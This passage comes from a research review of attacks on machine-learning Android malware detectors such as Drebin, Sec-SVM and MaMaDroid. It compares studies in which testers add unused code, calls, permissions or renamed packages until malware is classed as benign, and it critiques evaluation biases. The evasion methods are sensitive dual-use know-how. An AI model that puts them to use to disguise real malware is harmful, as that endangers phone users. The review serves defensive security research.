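Before mutating any malware, the researchers inserted each piece of benign code into an almost empty app and extracted the features to estimate the code's side effects. They discarded pieces that raised the score overall. For each malware sample, the search then ignored features the sample already had, ranked the remaining pieces by how far they lowered the score, and selected pieces until the predicted verdict was benign. The first step would have discarded the class in the invented example, which raised the score by 0.3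 in an empty app, even though it would have helped with some samples. The search therefore doesn't necessarily find the smallest possible addition.

Each detector was tested in two settings. In the low-confidence setting, the mutant only had to cross the threshold. In the high-confidence setting, its score had to reach the range typical of benign apps. The table shows how many of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set each detector recognised before mutation, and the share for which the transplantation tool finished without an error.

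| Detector and setting | Samples recognised | Finished without a tool error |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin, low confidence | 5,330 | 89.5% |
| Drebin, high confidence | 5,330 | 85.0% |
| Sec-SVM, low confidence | 4,108 | 80.4% |
| Sec-SVM, high confidence | 4,108 | 73.3% |

Every finished mutant evaded its detector, so Pierazzi and colleagues report a success rate of 100% in all four settings.

Adding the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than 2,000. The search took almost no time, since it only adds up weights. These times don't include collecting the benign code, which the tester can reuse as long as the detector's weights stay about the same. If developers retrain the detector often, the tester would have to repeat some of the collection.

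Pierazzi and colleagues chart the number of added features on a scale from 0 to 200 and give no averages. Evading Sec-SVM required more additions than evading Drebin, as its designers intended. 200 features are only 2% of the 10,000 that the detectors used, but they would be a large addition to an app with only a few dozen.

### What the 100% leaves out

The evasion rate counts only mutants that the tool finished. If tool errors count as failed attempts, the rate equals the share in the last column of the table, which ranges from 89.5% for Drebin at low confidence down to 73.3% for Sec-SVM at high confidence. These figures better measure how often the method worked, and they are still high enough to support the finding that both detectors are easy to fool with full access.

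Pierazzi and colleagues exclude the errors because they come from bugs in FlowDroid, the research software that did the transplantation, and not from any limit on what is possible. That is a fair reason if the question is whether an evasive mutant exists, but it is less convincing if the errors depend on how much code the tester adds, as they seem to. For each detector, the researchers mutated the same samples in both settings, yet errors rose from 10.5% to 15% for Drebin and from 19.6% to 26.7% for Sec-SVM when the mutants needed lower scores. One of the bugs prevented the software from writing large apps built for older versions of Android, and every addition makes an app larger.

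The 100% evasion rate is also partly due to the design of the search. The tester knew all the weights, could add any number of features, and kept adding code until the predicted score was low enough. Such a search will nearly always succeed against a linear detector with many negative weights. The rate is therefore a poor measure of how close a sample was to the threshold, and the size of the additions is more informative.

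Sec-SVM recognised 69% of the malware before any mutation, compared with 90% for Drebin. Missing almost a third of unmodified malware is a serious problem even if nobody tries to evade the detector. Pierazzi and colleagues had chosen Sec-SVM's cap so that it lost at most 2% on a measure averaged over all possible thresholds, but a small average loss can hide a large one at the threshold in use. They attribute part of the loss to their implementation, which didn't train quite as well as the standard software. The two detectors may also have had different false-alarm rates at these thresholds, so the gap between them doesn't reliably measure how much the cap reduces detection.

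### The random split

With a random split, a detector can train on apps from late 2018 and be tested on apps from early 2017. Detection rates measured this way tend to be too high, because in real use all new malware comes after the training data. Pierazzi and colleagues knew this, as some of them had published a study of the bias, and chose the random split deliberately. With a split by date, some of the malware would have differed from the training data because of drift, and they could not have separated the effect of drift from the effect of the mutations.

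The researchers also argue that a random split makes the tester's task harder, since a detector is probably more confident about malware that resembles its training data. This is plausible, and suggests that the evasion result would hold up on newer samples. But the 90% and 69% figures probably overestimate how much new malware these detectors would catch. The researchers used only one split because running all four settings took about a month, so the variation between splits is unknown.

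### The start-up test

Pierazzi and colleagues checked the mutants by installing and starting them on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. They call this a smoke test, a quick check for major damage, and acknowledge that it can't cover every path through an app.

Under their definition of equivalence, any two apps that start are equivalent if the test suite checks only whether an app starts. Malware that sends a message at night, or after the phone's signal changes, would pass such a suite even if it could no longer send the message. Yang and colleagues compared logs, which was a more demanding check.

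The case for preserved behaviour therefore rests on the design, in which the added code never runs and the app's own code stays in place. This is a good argument about the intended mutant, but the software may not have produced that mutant. FlowDroid has to take the app apart and write it out again, and the errors in the table show that this often went wrong. A bug that damages an app without stopping the software may go unnoticed. *DroidBreaker* found in 2026 that mutants from the original code installed but failed when they ran.

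### Changed features and the tester's effort

Demontis and colleagues had measured Sec-SVM's robustness by how many features a tester must change to evade it. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that this measure overstates its robustness. Their mutants for Sec-SVM had more added features than those for Drebin, but the two sets of apps were similar in size, code complexity, and numbers of permissions, API calls and web addresses. The same method evaded both detectors.

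The reasoning is easiest to follow with numbers. Take again the app that scores 2.4 above the threshold of a detector with weights of at most 0.25, which needs at least ten single changes. Now suppose that each transplanted piece of code brings five benign features at the full weight of −0.25 and nothing else. Two pieces lower the score by 2.5, which is enough. In general, if the score exceeds the threshold by $s$, no weight is larger than $k$ and no piece brings more than $m$ useful features, the tester needs more than

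$$\frac{s}{mk}$$

pieces, compared with more than $s/k$ single changes. The cap still raises the requirement, but the tester can offset it with larger pieces.

Side effects reduce this advantage. If each piece also adds two suspicious features worth +0.25 each, it lowers the score by only 0.75, and the tester needs four pieces instead of two. Larger pieces probably add more features that lower the score and more that raise it, so their net effect depends on which benign apps the tester takes them from.

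The comparison of finished apps is rather weak evidence for the conclusion. The app statistics include the malware's original contents, so even a substantial addition to a large app barely changes them. The samples also differed, because Sec-SVM had recognised about 1,200 fewer of them. The researchers report that most mutants fell within the normal range for benign apps, but that range covers 99.7% of benign apps, so it can include some very unusual ones.

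At low confidence, however, tool errors were almost twice as frequent for Sec-SVM as for Drebin. This fits Demontis and colleagues' expectation that a tester who must make more changes to evade a detector has more chances to break the app. If failed attempts count as effort, Sec-SVM did make the tester's task harder, but not nearly hard enough to prevent evasion.

The result also may not fully apply to Sec-SVM as Demontis and colleagues designed it. Their preferred version limited negative weights more tightly than positive ones, whereas Pierazzi and colleagues describe a single limit on the absolute size of the weights. Pierazzi and colleagues checked their implementation with Demontis and colleagues, but a version with a tighter limit on negative weights might have taken more transplanted code to evade.

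Later measurements support the point about blocks of code. Using a repaired version of the 2020 software on 100 samples, *DroidBreaker* reports an average of 20.7 changed features for Drebin and 26.6 for Sec-SVM, so Sec-SVM's cap raised the count by less than a third. The software had estimated only 5.0 and 13.3 in advance, because it left out much of what came with the transplanted code. On average, the mutants differed from the originals in more than 900 components, such as API calls, strings and permissions.

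When the tester in *DroidBreaker* made small, separate edits instead, evading Drebin took an average of 1.0 changed feature and evading Sec-SVM took 6.2. The cap increases the number of features a tester must change about sixfold if the tester can change them almost one at a time, but very little if the tester adds code in blocks.

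## Call-graph detectors and testers with limited access, 2018 to 2026

Drebin's vector records that an app contains a certain call but not what leads up to it, which may be why a few additions can change the verdict. A detector that also uses the program's structure might be harder to evade. From 2018 on, researchers tested this idea on detectors that use an app's call graph, whose nodes are functions and whose edges show which function can call which. In many of these tests, the tester also had much less access than Pierazzi and colleagues had allowed.

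### MaMaDroid

*MaMaDroid* (Onwuzurike, Mariconti and colleagues, 2017) described a detector of the same name that became a frequent target. It extracts the call graph by static analysis, lists the paths through it and replaces each call with a coarser name. A call to a function of the class java.lang.Throwable becomes "java.lang" in package mode and "java" in family mode. Family mode has 11 groups: nine families such as "java", one group for the developer's own code and one for code with scrambled names. Package mode has 340 groups.

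MaMaDroid then counts how often a call in one group leads to a call in another. If $O_{jk}$ is the number of times group $k$ follows group $j$, the transition probability is

$$P_{jk}=\frac{O_{jk}}{\sum_i O_{ji}}.$$

These probabilities are the features, 121 of them in family mode and 115,600 in package mode. A classifier such as a random forest learns from them.

Onwuzurike and colleagues expected this representation to stay useful as Android changed. Each release adds functions, but most belong to existing packages, so a detector trained on old apps can still match them to packages it knows. The order of calls can also help identify malware when the calls themselves are common in harmless apps. Any app with permission to record sound may use Android's recorder, but malware that eavesdrops may use it only after checking which apps are running.

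The tests of MaMaDroid used 8,500 benign and 35,500 malicious apps and reported the F-measure, which combines the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are correct. MaMaDroid scored up to 0.99 on apps from the same year as the training data, about 0.86 on apps a year newer and 0.75 on apps two years newer. An earlier detector based on individual calls scored 0.46 and 0.42 on the newer apps. But most of MaMaDroid's durability seems to come from the coarser names, because a variant that ignored the order of calls and used only the frequency of each group scored 0.81 and 0.76 on the same newer apps.

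They argued that adding useless calls to evade detection would not change the probabilities much. They conceded that an attacker might inject enough calls to make malware resemble a benign app, but left that experiment for later.

### How added calls dilute a probability

Suppose an app's own code makes 40 calls, 30 to the android family and 10 to the java family. The transition probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. If a tester adds 20 harmless calls to java without removing anything, both probabilities become 30/60 = 0.50, which makes the classifier's input quite different.

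In an app a hundred times larger, with 3,000 of 4,000 calls going to android, the same 20 additions lower the probability only to 3,000/4,020, or 0.746. Lowering it to 0.50 would take 2,000. In general, if a group makes $N$ calls and the tester adds $a$ calls from it to other groups, the probability becomes

$$P'_{jk}=P_{jk}\,\frac{N}{N+a}.$$

So the argument of Onwuzurike and colleagues holds only for groups that make many calls. If a group makes no calls, all its probabilities are 0, and adding a single call raises one of them to 1, the largest possible change in a feature.

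A tester has to add the right number of calls to evade MaMaDroid, which isn't necessary with Drebin. Each added call changes every non-zero probability that MaMaDroid computes for the group making the call.

### *Android HIV*

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Android HIV*, ran the experiment that Onwuzurike and colleagues had put off. They built MaMaDroid from its published code and trained it on malware from Drebin's collection and 5,879 benign apps from 2014. They held back 1,000 malicious samples, having checked that these could be installed and started.

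Their testers always knew which features the detector used. Some also had its training data, some could submit apps to it, and some had both kinds of access. Testers without the training data used newer malware from another archive and benign apps from another store. This is more realistic than the experiments by Abaid and colleagues, which used a shared malware collection. Every tester trained a neural network as a substitute for the detector and used it to choose which calls to add. There were two search methods, one that optimised all the additions together and one that made them step by step.

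The table gives the share of all 1,000 samples that MaMaDroid labelled benign in family mode, for two of the four classifiers.

| Tester's access | Random forest, joint search | Random forest, stepwise search | Nearest neighbour, joint search | Nearest neighbour, stepwise search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mutation | 4% | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| Features only | 56% | 62% | 15% | 61% |
| Features and training data | 58% | 80% | 18% | 76% |
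| Features and queries | 99% | 72% | 63% | 70% |
| All three | 99% | 89% | 76% | 85% |

The effect of limited access depends heavily on the search method. Queries made most of the difference for the joint search and the training data hardly mattered, while the stepwise search gained more from the training data than from queries. With either method, a tester who knew only the features still got more than half of the samples past the random forest.

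With all three kinds of access, the stepwise search needed an average of 23 added calls for the random forest and only 2 for a support vector machine. It got every sample past the random forest in package mode, with an average of 814 added calls, and 89% in family mode, with an average of 35. Chen and colleagues took the larger number of calls in package mode as a sign that finer features resist evasion better. They also remarked that adding more calls takes the tester little effort, since a program does it.

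The paper's best-known figure, a fall in MaMaDroid's detection rate from 96% to 1%, relies on a weakness that has little to do with transition probabilities. MaMaDroid's published code assigned each call to a family by the start of its package name. Chen and colleagues added classes with names like those of Android's packages, which let them add calls from any family to any other. Onwuzurike and colleagues had foreseen this trick and wrote that MaMaDroid already prevented it by checking class names against a list. The two accounts conflict, perhaps because the published code and the extended paper correspond to different versions of MaMaDroid.

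Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a stricter method, in which the app's own code calls real system functions that have no effect. When the mutants only had to cross the substitute model's boundary, 18% to 29% evaded MaMaDroid, depending on the classifier. When the tester aimed well beyond the boundary, 45% to 64% did. For the random forest, the figure was 59%, with an average of 2,021 added calls. These rates better measure how well the transition probabilities themselves resist change. They show considerable brittleness, but MaMaDroid still caught about half of the mutants.

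Drebin did worse in the same study. With all three kinds of access, the tester got 99% of the samples past it by adding an average of 3.5 features, mostly API calls in code that never runs. When the tester knew only the features, 60% got past. Mutants made to fool a substitute detector don't always fool the real one. When Chen and colleagues let the tester add only Android's own permissions, 91% of the mutants fooled the substitute but only 9% fooled Drebin. When the tester could also add custom permissions, 97.7% fooled the substitute and 74% fooled Drebin.

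All the mutants made for MaMaDroid could be installed and started. Chen and colleagues presumed that the malware still behaved as before, because the added calls do nothing. They said this was difficult to check.

### *MaMaDroid 2.0*

Berger, Mariconti and colleagues (2022) attacked MaMaDroid, which Mariconti had helped design. In *MaMaDroid 2.0*, they moved parts of an app's code to packages with new names and updated the references, without adding any calls. MaMaDroid then assigned the same calls to different families.

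Berger and colleagues used about 73,000 benign apps and 6,000 malicious ones, and first varied the share of benign apps in training. The tests by Onwuzurike and colleagues had included nearly as many malicious apps as benign ones, or more. As Berger and colleagues went from roughly one benign app per malicious one to about twelve, the random forest's detection rate on unaltered malware fell by around 50 percentage points. The nearest-neighbour classifiers ended up detecting almost none of it. They were also the only classifiers that the mutations hardly affected, but they had few detections left to lose.

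A single decision tree worked best with the larger share of benign apps, so Berger and colleagues built their improved detector on it. They combined MaMaDroid's probabilities with the permissions that many apps request. The table shows the share of malware that the tree detected with each set of features. In the random version, the tester chose at random what code to move and where. In the other two versions, the tester moved as much code as possible and chose the new family using statistics on the training data or on malware alone.

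| Features | Unaltered | Random move | Move based on training data | Move based on malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition probabilities | 84% | 27% | 7% | 5% |
| Permissions | 91% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Both | 96% | 92% | 90% | 90% |

The tester who knew only malware did slightly better than the one with the training data, so that data gave no advantage here. The random move also shows that evasion required little skill.

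Permissions explain most of the combined detector's apparent success in the bottom row. Moving code doesn't change an app's permissions, so the detector in the middle row, which uses only permissions, is unaffected. Berger and colleagues then tried mutations designed for Drebin, which do alter permissions. The tree trained on permissions detected 49% of one kind of mutant and none of the other two, while the combined detector caught at least 97% of each kind. In each test, one of the combined detector's two sets of features was more or less intact. None of the experiments changed both sets in the same app, which a tester who knew about the new detector would do.

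As with the naming trick in *Android HIV*, a reliable list of genuine system classes should defeat much of this attack. Berger and colleagues describe the rebuilt apps as fully functional but don't report running them.

### Evading call graphs with labels alone

*Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) presents BagAmmo, a system for a tester who knows that the detector uses a call graph, but not how coarsely it groups the functions or which classifier it uses. The tester receives only a label for each app, not a score. BagAmmo uses evolutionary search to choose which calls to add, guided by a substitute model that it trains on those labels. Without using false names, it adds calls between functions that the malware already uses and places them where they never run.

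The researchers tested BagAmmo against 32 target detectors. Thirty combined either MaMaDroid or APIGraph, which groups functions of similar meaning, with one of five classifiers and one of three levels of detail. The other two used a graph convolutional network, a neural network that computes features from a graph's nodes and their neighbours. The data consisted of 21,399 benign and 22,975 malicious apps, and for each target the researchers mutated 100 samples that it had detected as malware.

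Every mutated sample evaded 30 of the targets, and 99 of 100 evaded each of the other two. Evasion took an average of 7 to 19 rounds of interaction with the detector, depending on the target. Li and colleagues write elsewhere that a successful mutant takes dozens of queries, or several hundred if the tester wants to reduce the number of added calls.

The calls BagAmmo adds always start in the malware's own functions, much as in the stricter method of Chen and colleagues. That method had an evasion rate of 59% against MaMaDroid with a random forest in family mode. BagAmmo's rate was 100%, and the calls it added amounted to 2.1% of the graph's edges. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different data, but it suggests that much of MaMaDroid's partial resistance in 2018 was due to the attack's weaker search.

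The additions varied in size far more than the evasion rate did. They ranged from 1.2% of the edges for one version of APIGraph to 20.5% for one of the graph networks. Across MaMaDroid and APIGraph, additions averaged 5.5% for the random forests and 13.9% for ordinary neural networks. They did not grow consistently with finer detail, averaging 7.1% for families, 10.3% for packages and 7.9% for classes, though the same percentage means more calls in a graph with more edges.

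Newer malware was no harder to disguise. Li and colleagues trained MaMaDroid on apps from 2016 up to a given year and tested it on apps from the following year, and BagAmmo evaded it every time. Evasion usually took fewer additions when the training set had ten benign apps for each malicious one, because a detector trained on that ratio is more likely to label an app benign.

They ran 50 pairs of originals and mutants on an emulator and found that the two programs in each pair looked and performed the same. They also confirmed from log entries that none of the inserted calls ran. This is better evidence than a start-up test, though the emulator runs may not have triggered every malicious act.

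BagAmmo still requires the tester to know that the detector uses a call graph. EvadeDroid, which Li and colleagues discuss as related work, does not require this, and uses random search to find suitable code in benign apps. AdvDroidZero, also from 2023, is another query-based method for a tester with no knowledge of the detector.

### What a score adds

Li and colleagues also compared two versions of an older reinforcement-learning method, and the one that used the detector's scores did better than the one that used only labels. BagAmmo outperformed both without the scores, so a better search can make up for not having them.

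*EAGLE* (Shu and Yan, 2023) lets the tester see the detector's scores. It uses LIME, a tool that explains the verdict on one app by fitting a simple linear model to the detector's scores for variants of that app. EAGLE alters the features that LIME identifies as signs of malware, keeps the mutant with the lowest score and repeats.

They attacked detectors based on four kinds of features:

- the permissions an app requests;
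- counts of pairs of consecutive instructions;
- counts of API calls;
- counts of labels in the call graph, where a function's label depends on its own instructions and on the functions it calls.

For comparison, another tester chose the features to change at random but still kept the mutant with the lowest score. Each cell below gives the evasion rates on two datasets, of 161 and 350 samples. Ten samples in the second dataset could not be rebuilt, so its highest possible rate was 97.1%.

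| Features | Random forest, random changes | Random forest, guided changes | Neural network, random changes | Neural network, guided changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 100%, 97.1% | 100%, 97.1% | 100%, 97.1% | 100%, 97.1% |
| Instruction pairs | 15.5%, 13.4% | 100%, 94.6% | 100%, 90.3% | 100%, 93.1% |
| API calls | 99.4%, 94.6% | 100%, 96.2% | 100%, 94.9% | 100%, 97.1% |
| Call graph | 6.8%, 8.9% | 95.0%, 96.3% | 95.0%, 43.4% | 95.0%, 94.6% |

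Richer features made the random forest much harder to evade when the tester changed features at random, but guided changes removed almost all of that advantage. The resistance to random changes may also come more from the length of the feature vector than from the program structure it records. The richer vectors had more than 20,000 instruction pairs and 32,768 graph labels, compared with only 457 permissions and about 1,000 API calls, so a random choice of 100 features would often miss the important ones. Length can't be the full explanation, because random changes worked well against the neural network that used the same instruction pairs.

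The number of queries this guidance needs is hard to estimate. Shu and Yan report averages of about 3 to 16 rounds per successful mutant, but each round includes at least ten variants as well as the samples that LIME needs. Those samples are altered feature vectors, which a detector that accepts only APKs could not score directly, so the tester has more access than "black-box" suggests. Shu and Yan also assume that the tester can avoid any defence that blocks users who send too many queries. They ran the finished mutants on an emulator to check that the apps worked, but don't report comparing the mutants' malicious behaviour with that of the originals.

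### Detectors that faced borrowed mutants

In these experiments, detectors kept most of their detection rate mainly when the tester had made the mutants for a different detector. Mutants that Shu and Yan made for a random forest evaded the neural network with the same features in 66.3% of cases on average, while mutants made for the neural network evaded the random forest in only 8.4%. Random forests were therefore the safer choice against mutants made for another detector, although BagAmmo needed smaller changes to evade them than to evade neural networks.

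Replacing counts with frequencies also helped to some extent. The frequencies of an app's API calls add up to 100%, so adding more of one call lowers the share of every other, and the tester can't set the features one at a time. On average, 58.6% of the mutants made for count-based detectors evaded the corresponding frequency-based ones. However, MaMaDroid's probabilities are tied together in the same way, and BagAmmo evaded MaMaDroid by attacking it directly. The rate for frequencies was probably lower because the mutants were made for a different detector.

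The same caution applies to the original version of the call-graph detector in Shu and Yan's tests. It encodes the label counts as a long row of zeros and ones. Borrowed mutants evaded it in only 12.3% of cases on average, but Shu and Yan's method couldn't easily attack that encoding directly, and a method designed for it might do much better.

*MASKDROID* (2024), which also used a substitute to choose the changes, compared graph-based detectors with Drebin. Drebin was the most vulnerable, with an evasion rate of 100%. This agrees with the finding in *Android HIV* that a graph offers some protection when the tester has to work through a substitute.

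Finally, Shu and Yan combined their four detectors and raised an alarm if any one of them did. A mutant then had to evade all four, so the tester changed it for one detector after another. When the tester had access to the detectors being attacked, between 70% and 100% of the samples still evaded detection. (Shu and Yan put the lower end at 78.7%, but their counts include a case of 50 out of 71.) When the target used frequencies and the tester had only the count-based version, the rate fell to between 4% and 14% on the more varied dataset, but was still between 43% and 81% on the other. Combining the detectors this way also combines their false alarms.

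## Which features the verdict rests on, 2017 to 2026

A tester who edits dozens of features at once can't tell from the evasion rate which of them mattered, or whether the detector relied on signs of malicious behaviour or on incidental details of its training data. To get more direct evidence, some researchers calculated how much each feature contributes to a verdict, and others varied the composition of the training and test data and measured how accuracy on unmodified apps changed.

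### Attributing a verdict to features

A linear detector's weights give each feature's contribution to the verdict, but in non-linear detectors that contribution must be estimated. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* compares three ways to estimate it.

The plain gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ measures how steeply the score changes with feature $i$. It often gives high values to features that the app doesn't contain, which makes a poor explanation of that app's verdict. Gradient*Input therefore multiplies the slope by $x_i$, so absent features count as zero. Integrated Gradients also allows for slopes that change along the way. It averages them along a straight line from an empty vector to the app's own:

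$$r_i(x)=x_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

For a linear detector the slope is $w_i$ everywhere, so the last two methods both return the ordinary contribution $w_i x_i$. A random forest has no usable slopes because its output changes in jumps, so *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* trained a smooth substitute on the forest's verdicts and explained the substitute instead. The substitute agreed with the forest on more than 99% of test apps. The researchers then scaled the values so that their absolute values add up to 100% for each app.

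An attribution can show that a detector uses a feature, but not that the feature is related to harm. Judging that requires knowing what the feature means and how often it occurs in malicious and benign apps.

### Frequent, rare and uninformative features

*Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* lists those frequencies beside the attributions for three apps from Drebin's data. Some influential features make sense, such as the permission to send text messages, which occurs in 54% of the malware and 3% of the benign apps. Others are harder to defend, such as LAUNCHER, an intent that marks the component that opens when the user starts the app. It occurs in 94% of the malware and 96% of the benign apps, so it is almost no help in telling them apart. Yet on one benign app it made up 15% of the linear classifier's total relevance and 18% of the random forest's, in both cases as evidence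 that the app was benign.

Rare features can also weigh heavily in a verdict. For one sample of the SmsWatcher family, three component names made up 29% of the linear classifier's relevance, though each occurred in only 0.04% of the malware (about two samples). These names are superficial clues, but the linear classifier recognised the sample because it had learned them. The forest gave them little relevance and missed the sample.

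When relevance was averaged over many apps, the linear classifier, the forest and a support vector machine with a curved boundary all concentrated it on a few features, which were largely the same for all three. The researchers concluded that whether a mutant made for one classifier also fools another depends more on the training data than on the algorithm. The evidence for the forest is weaker because its attributions came from a substitute model of the same type as the support vector machine.

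Abaid and colleagues had also found a random forest much harder to evade than a linear classifier, so similar average relevances don't guarantee similar robustness.

### Even explanations and robustness

If a verdict draws on many features about equally, a few changes should matter less. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* tests this idea. Let $F(r,k)$ be the share of an app's total relevance that its $k$ most relevant features carry, out of $m$. The evenness of the explanation is

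$$\mathcal E=\frac{2}{m-1}\Bigl[m-\sum_{k=1}^{m}F(r,k)\Bigr],$$

which is 1 when all features count equally and 0 when one feature decides everything.

The researchers trained five classifiers on Drebin's data and on the newer apps used in *Tesseract*, a study of experimental bias. They then added features to the vectors of 1,000 malware samples and summarised how well detection of each sample held up as they added more. The table gives the correlation between this robustness and evenness, measured with Integrated Gradients.

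| Classifier | Apps from 2010–2012 | Apps from 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Linear SVM (Drebin) | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| SVM with a curved boundary | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Explanations that spread weight more evenly across features correlate with greater robustness, though only weakly for some classifiers on the newer apps. The study's text reports p-values below 0.01 throughout, but its table lists the p-value for ridge regression's correlation of 0.18 only as below 0.1. The plain gradient was useless for gauging robustness because it is the same for every app in linear classifiers, and for the nonlinear classifier its correlation with robustness was 0.04 on the older apps and −0.78 on the newer ones.

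These correlations compare samples within one classifier, and evenness predicts the number of changes poorly. With Sec-SVM, a FakeInstaller sample with an evenness of 73% took 31 additions to disguise, while a Plankton sample with an evenness of 63% took 39. This is probably because many more features shared the relevance in the Plankton sample, where the largest feature carried 0.9% of the total, compared with 3.5% in the FakeInstaller sample.

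An explanation can spread relevance evenly across features and still not be sensible. Of the ten features that Sec-SVM relied on most for the FakeInstaller sample, six were component names. The curved classifier, which spread its relevance less evenly, had only one in its top ten. Capping the weights makes a detector use more features, and some of the extra ones may be details that a developer can rename. The experiment allowed features to be added but not removed, so it couldn't reveal this weakness.

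### Learning the market instead of the malware

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) traced one superficial clue to the way researchers collect apps. The team, which included two of Drebin's designers, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found spurious correlations in 20% of them, where something unrelated to the security problem separated the classes and gave the classifier a shortcut.

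Their Android example uses AndroZoo, a collection in which an app picked at random has about an 80% chance of coming from Google's store. An app that at least ten scanners flag has about a 70% chance of coming from a Chinese market. A researcher who ignores origin when sampling will therefore tend to get benign apps from Google's store and malware from Chinese markets. The Drebin dataset has a similar imbalance.

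To measure the effect, Arp and colleagues combined 10,000 benign apps from Google's store with 1,000 malicious ones from two Chinese markets, then repeated the experiment with 1,000 malicious apps from Google's store instead. With Drebin's features, a linear classifier detected 96.4% of the malware in the mixed set and 84.6% in the Google-only set. With features based on sequences of instructions, detection fell from 88.3% to 73.4%. Overall accuracy with Drebin's features fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, but a classifier that called every app benign would have scored 91% on either set.

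One of the five strongest signs of a benign app was the address play.google.com, which is good evidence that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the store. The fall in detection is weaker evidence, because malware that got into Google's store may be harder to recognise than malware from the Chinese markets. Testing the classifier trained on the mixed set on malware from Google's store, and comparing it with a classifier trained only on apps from that store, would have shown how much this shortcut reduced detection.

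### Time splits and class ratios

Detectors can also use dates as a shortcut. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) set three conditions for a realistic test. Every training app must be older than every test app, the benign and malicious apps must come from the same period, and the share of malware in the test must match its share in the real world. Estimates of the real-world share ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and the team chose 10%.

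The last condition matters because the F-measure depends on the proportion of malware in the test set. If $P$ is the share of alarms that are correct and $R$ the share of malware detected, then $F_1=2PR/(P+R)$. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 80% of malware and raises false alarms on 5% of benign apps. Among 100 malicious and 900 benign apps, it raises 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so $P$ is 0.64 and $F_1$ is 0.71. Among 900 malicious and 100 benign apps, the same detector raises 720 correct alarms and 5 false ones, and $F_1$ rises to 0.89.

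Pendlebury and colleagues tested Drebin and MaMaDroid on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. The table shows the F-measure under four ways of dividing the apps, with the same share of malware in training and testing.

| Division of the apps | Drebin, 10% malware | Drebin, 90% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, all periods mixed | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
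| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| Benign and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.96 |

Under realistic conditions, Drebin's score falls from 0.91 to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's from 0.83 to 0.32. The decline almost disappears when 90% of the test set is malware. But labelling every app malicious would score 0.95 on such a set, so the scores of 0.94 and 0.96 show hardly any skill.

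In the third row, the malware in the test is newer than the malware in training, as it should be, but the benign apps come from other periods. MaMaDroid scores twice as high there as in the realistic test. Pendlebury and colleagues suggest that a classifier can then learn to recognize an app's age, for example from calls to functions that Android didn't have when the malware appeared. Onwuzurike and colleagues collected their benign and malicious apps from different periods, and up to 86% of their apps were malicious. This helps explain why MaMaDroid scored 0.75 on apps two years newer in their tests.

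To compare detectors over time, Pendlebury and colleagues calculate the F-measure $f(x_k)$ for each of $N$ test months and take the area under the curve:

$$\mathrm{AUT}=\frac{1}{N-1}\Bigl[\tfrac12 f(x_1)+f(x_2)+\dots+f(x_{N-1})+\tfrac12 f(x_N)\Bigr].$$

Over 24 months this came to 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network using Drebin's features. MaMaDroid would have ranked first by the best scores in the original papers. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, enlarged the dataset to 259,230 apps spanning five years and again reported that performance can fall by up to 50% once the biases are removed.

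Nobody was trying to fool the detectors in these tests, so the decline wasn't caused by evasion. Much of what the detectors had learned stopped being useful within two years. Detectors that relied on incidental names and addresses would be expected to decline this way, but so would detectors that relied entirely on behaviour, if new malware behaved differently. Drift alone therefore isn't enough to determine which kind of feature the detectors relied on.

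### One permission that changes the verdict

Bostani (2025), in *Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection*, came closer to isolating a superficial feature. He trained Drebin on 45,000 benign and 5,000 malicious apps from Pierazzi and colleagues' data. The feature with the most negative weight, which is the strongest single sign of a benign app, was again an address in Google's store.

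He then looked for a feature that most benign apps had and some malware lacked, and chose the permission to use the Internet. Adding only this permission to the malware that lacked it lowered Drebin's detection rate from 96.4% to 86.3%. Requesting Internet access does not make an app harmless, so a tenth of these verdicts depended on weak evidence.

In the older data, the linear classifier in *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* treated the same permission as a sign of malware instead. The permission appeared in 96% of the malware from 2010 to 2012 and 83% of the benign apps. A weight also depends on the other features in the model, so the reversal alone doesn't prove that the classifiers had learned the mix of apps in their training data. But Internet access means the same thing in both periods, which suggests that they had.

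As a remedy, Bostani grouped features that often occur together and replaced each group with one new feature, which switches on only when enough of the group is present. Adding an isolated feature then usually has no effect. The table compares this version with three others. The transplantation method of Pierazzi and colleagues had full access to each detector, while EvadeDroid had access only to its labels and was limited to ten queries.

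| Detector | Unaltered malware detected | Detected after transplantation | Average features added by transplantation | Detected after EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 87.2% | 0.0% | 9.2 | 26.8% |
| Sec-SVM | 77.0% | 6.6% | 37.9 | 31.9% |
| Drebin with 500 selected features | 79.5% | 0.6% | 19.6 | 45.9% |
| Drebin with grouped features | 77.5% | 13.8% | 86.1 | 87.0% |

Grouping helped a great deal against the tester with limited access but much less against the one with full access. It also lowered the detection rate on unaltered malware by almost ten percentage points.

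Bostani attributes the improvement to fewer spurious correlations, since a group of features should reflect something the app does. But in his own example, the group with the most negative weight contains three Alibaba and Taobao web addresses, three activity names and one permission, which look more like traces of a shared software library than a function of the app. Grouping also reduces the influence of any single feature, much as capping the weights does, which could explain the robustness even if the groups reflect the app's behavior no better than the features they replaced.

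### Three explanations of brittleness

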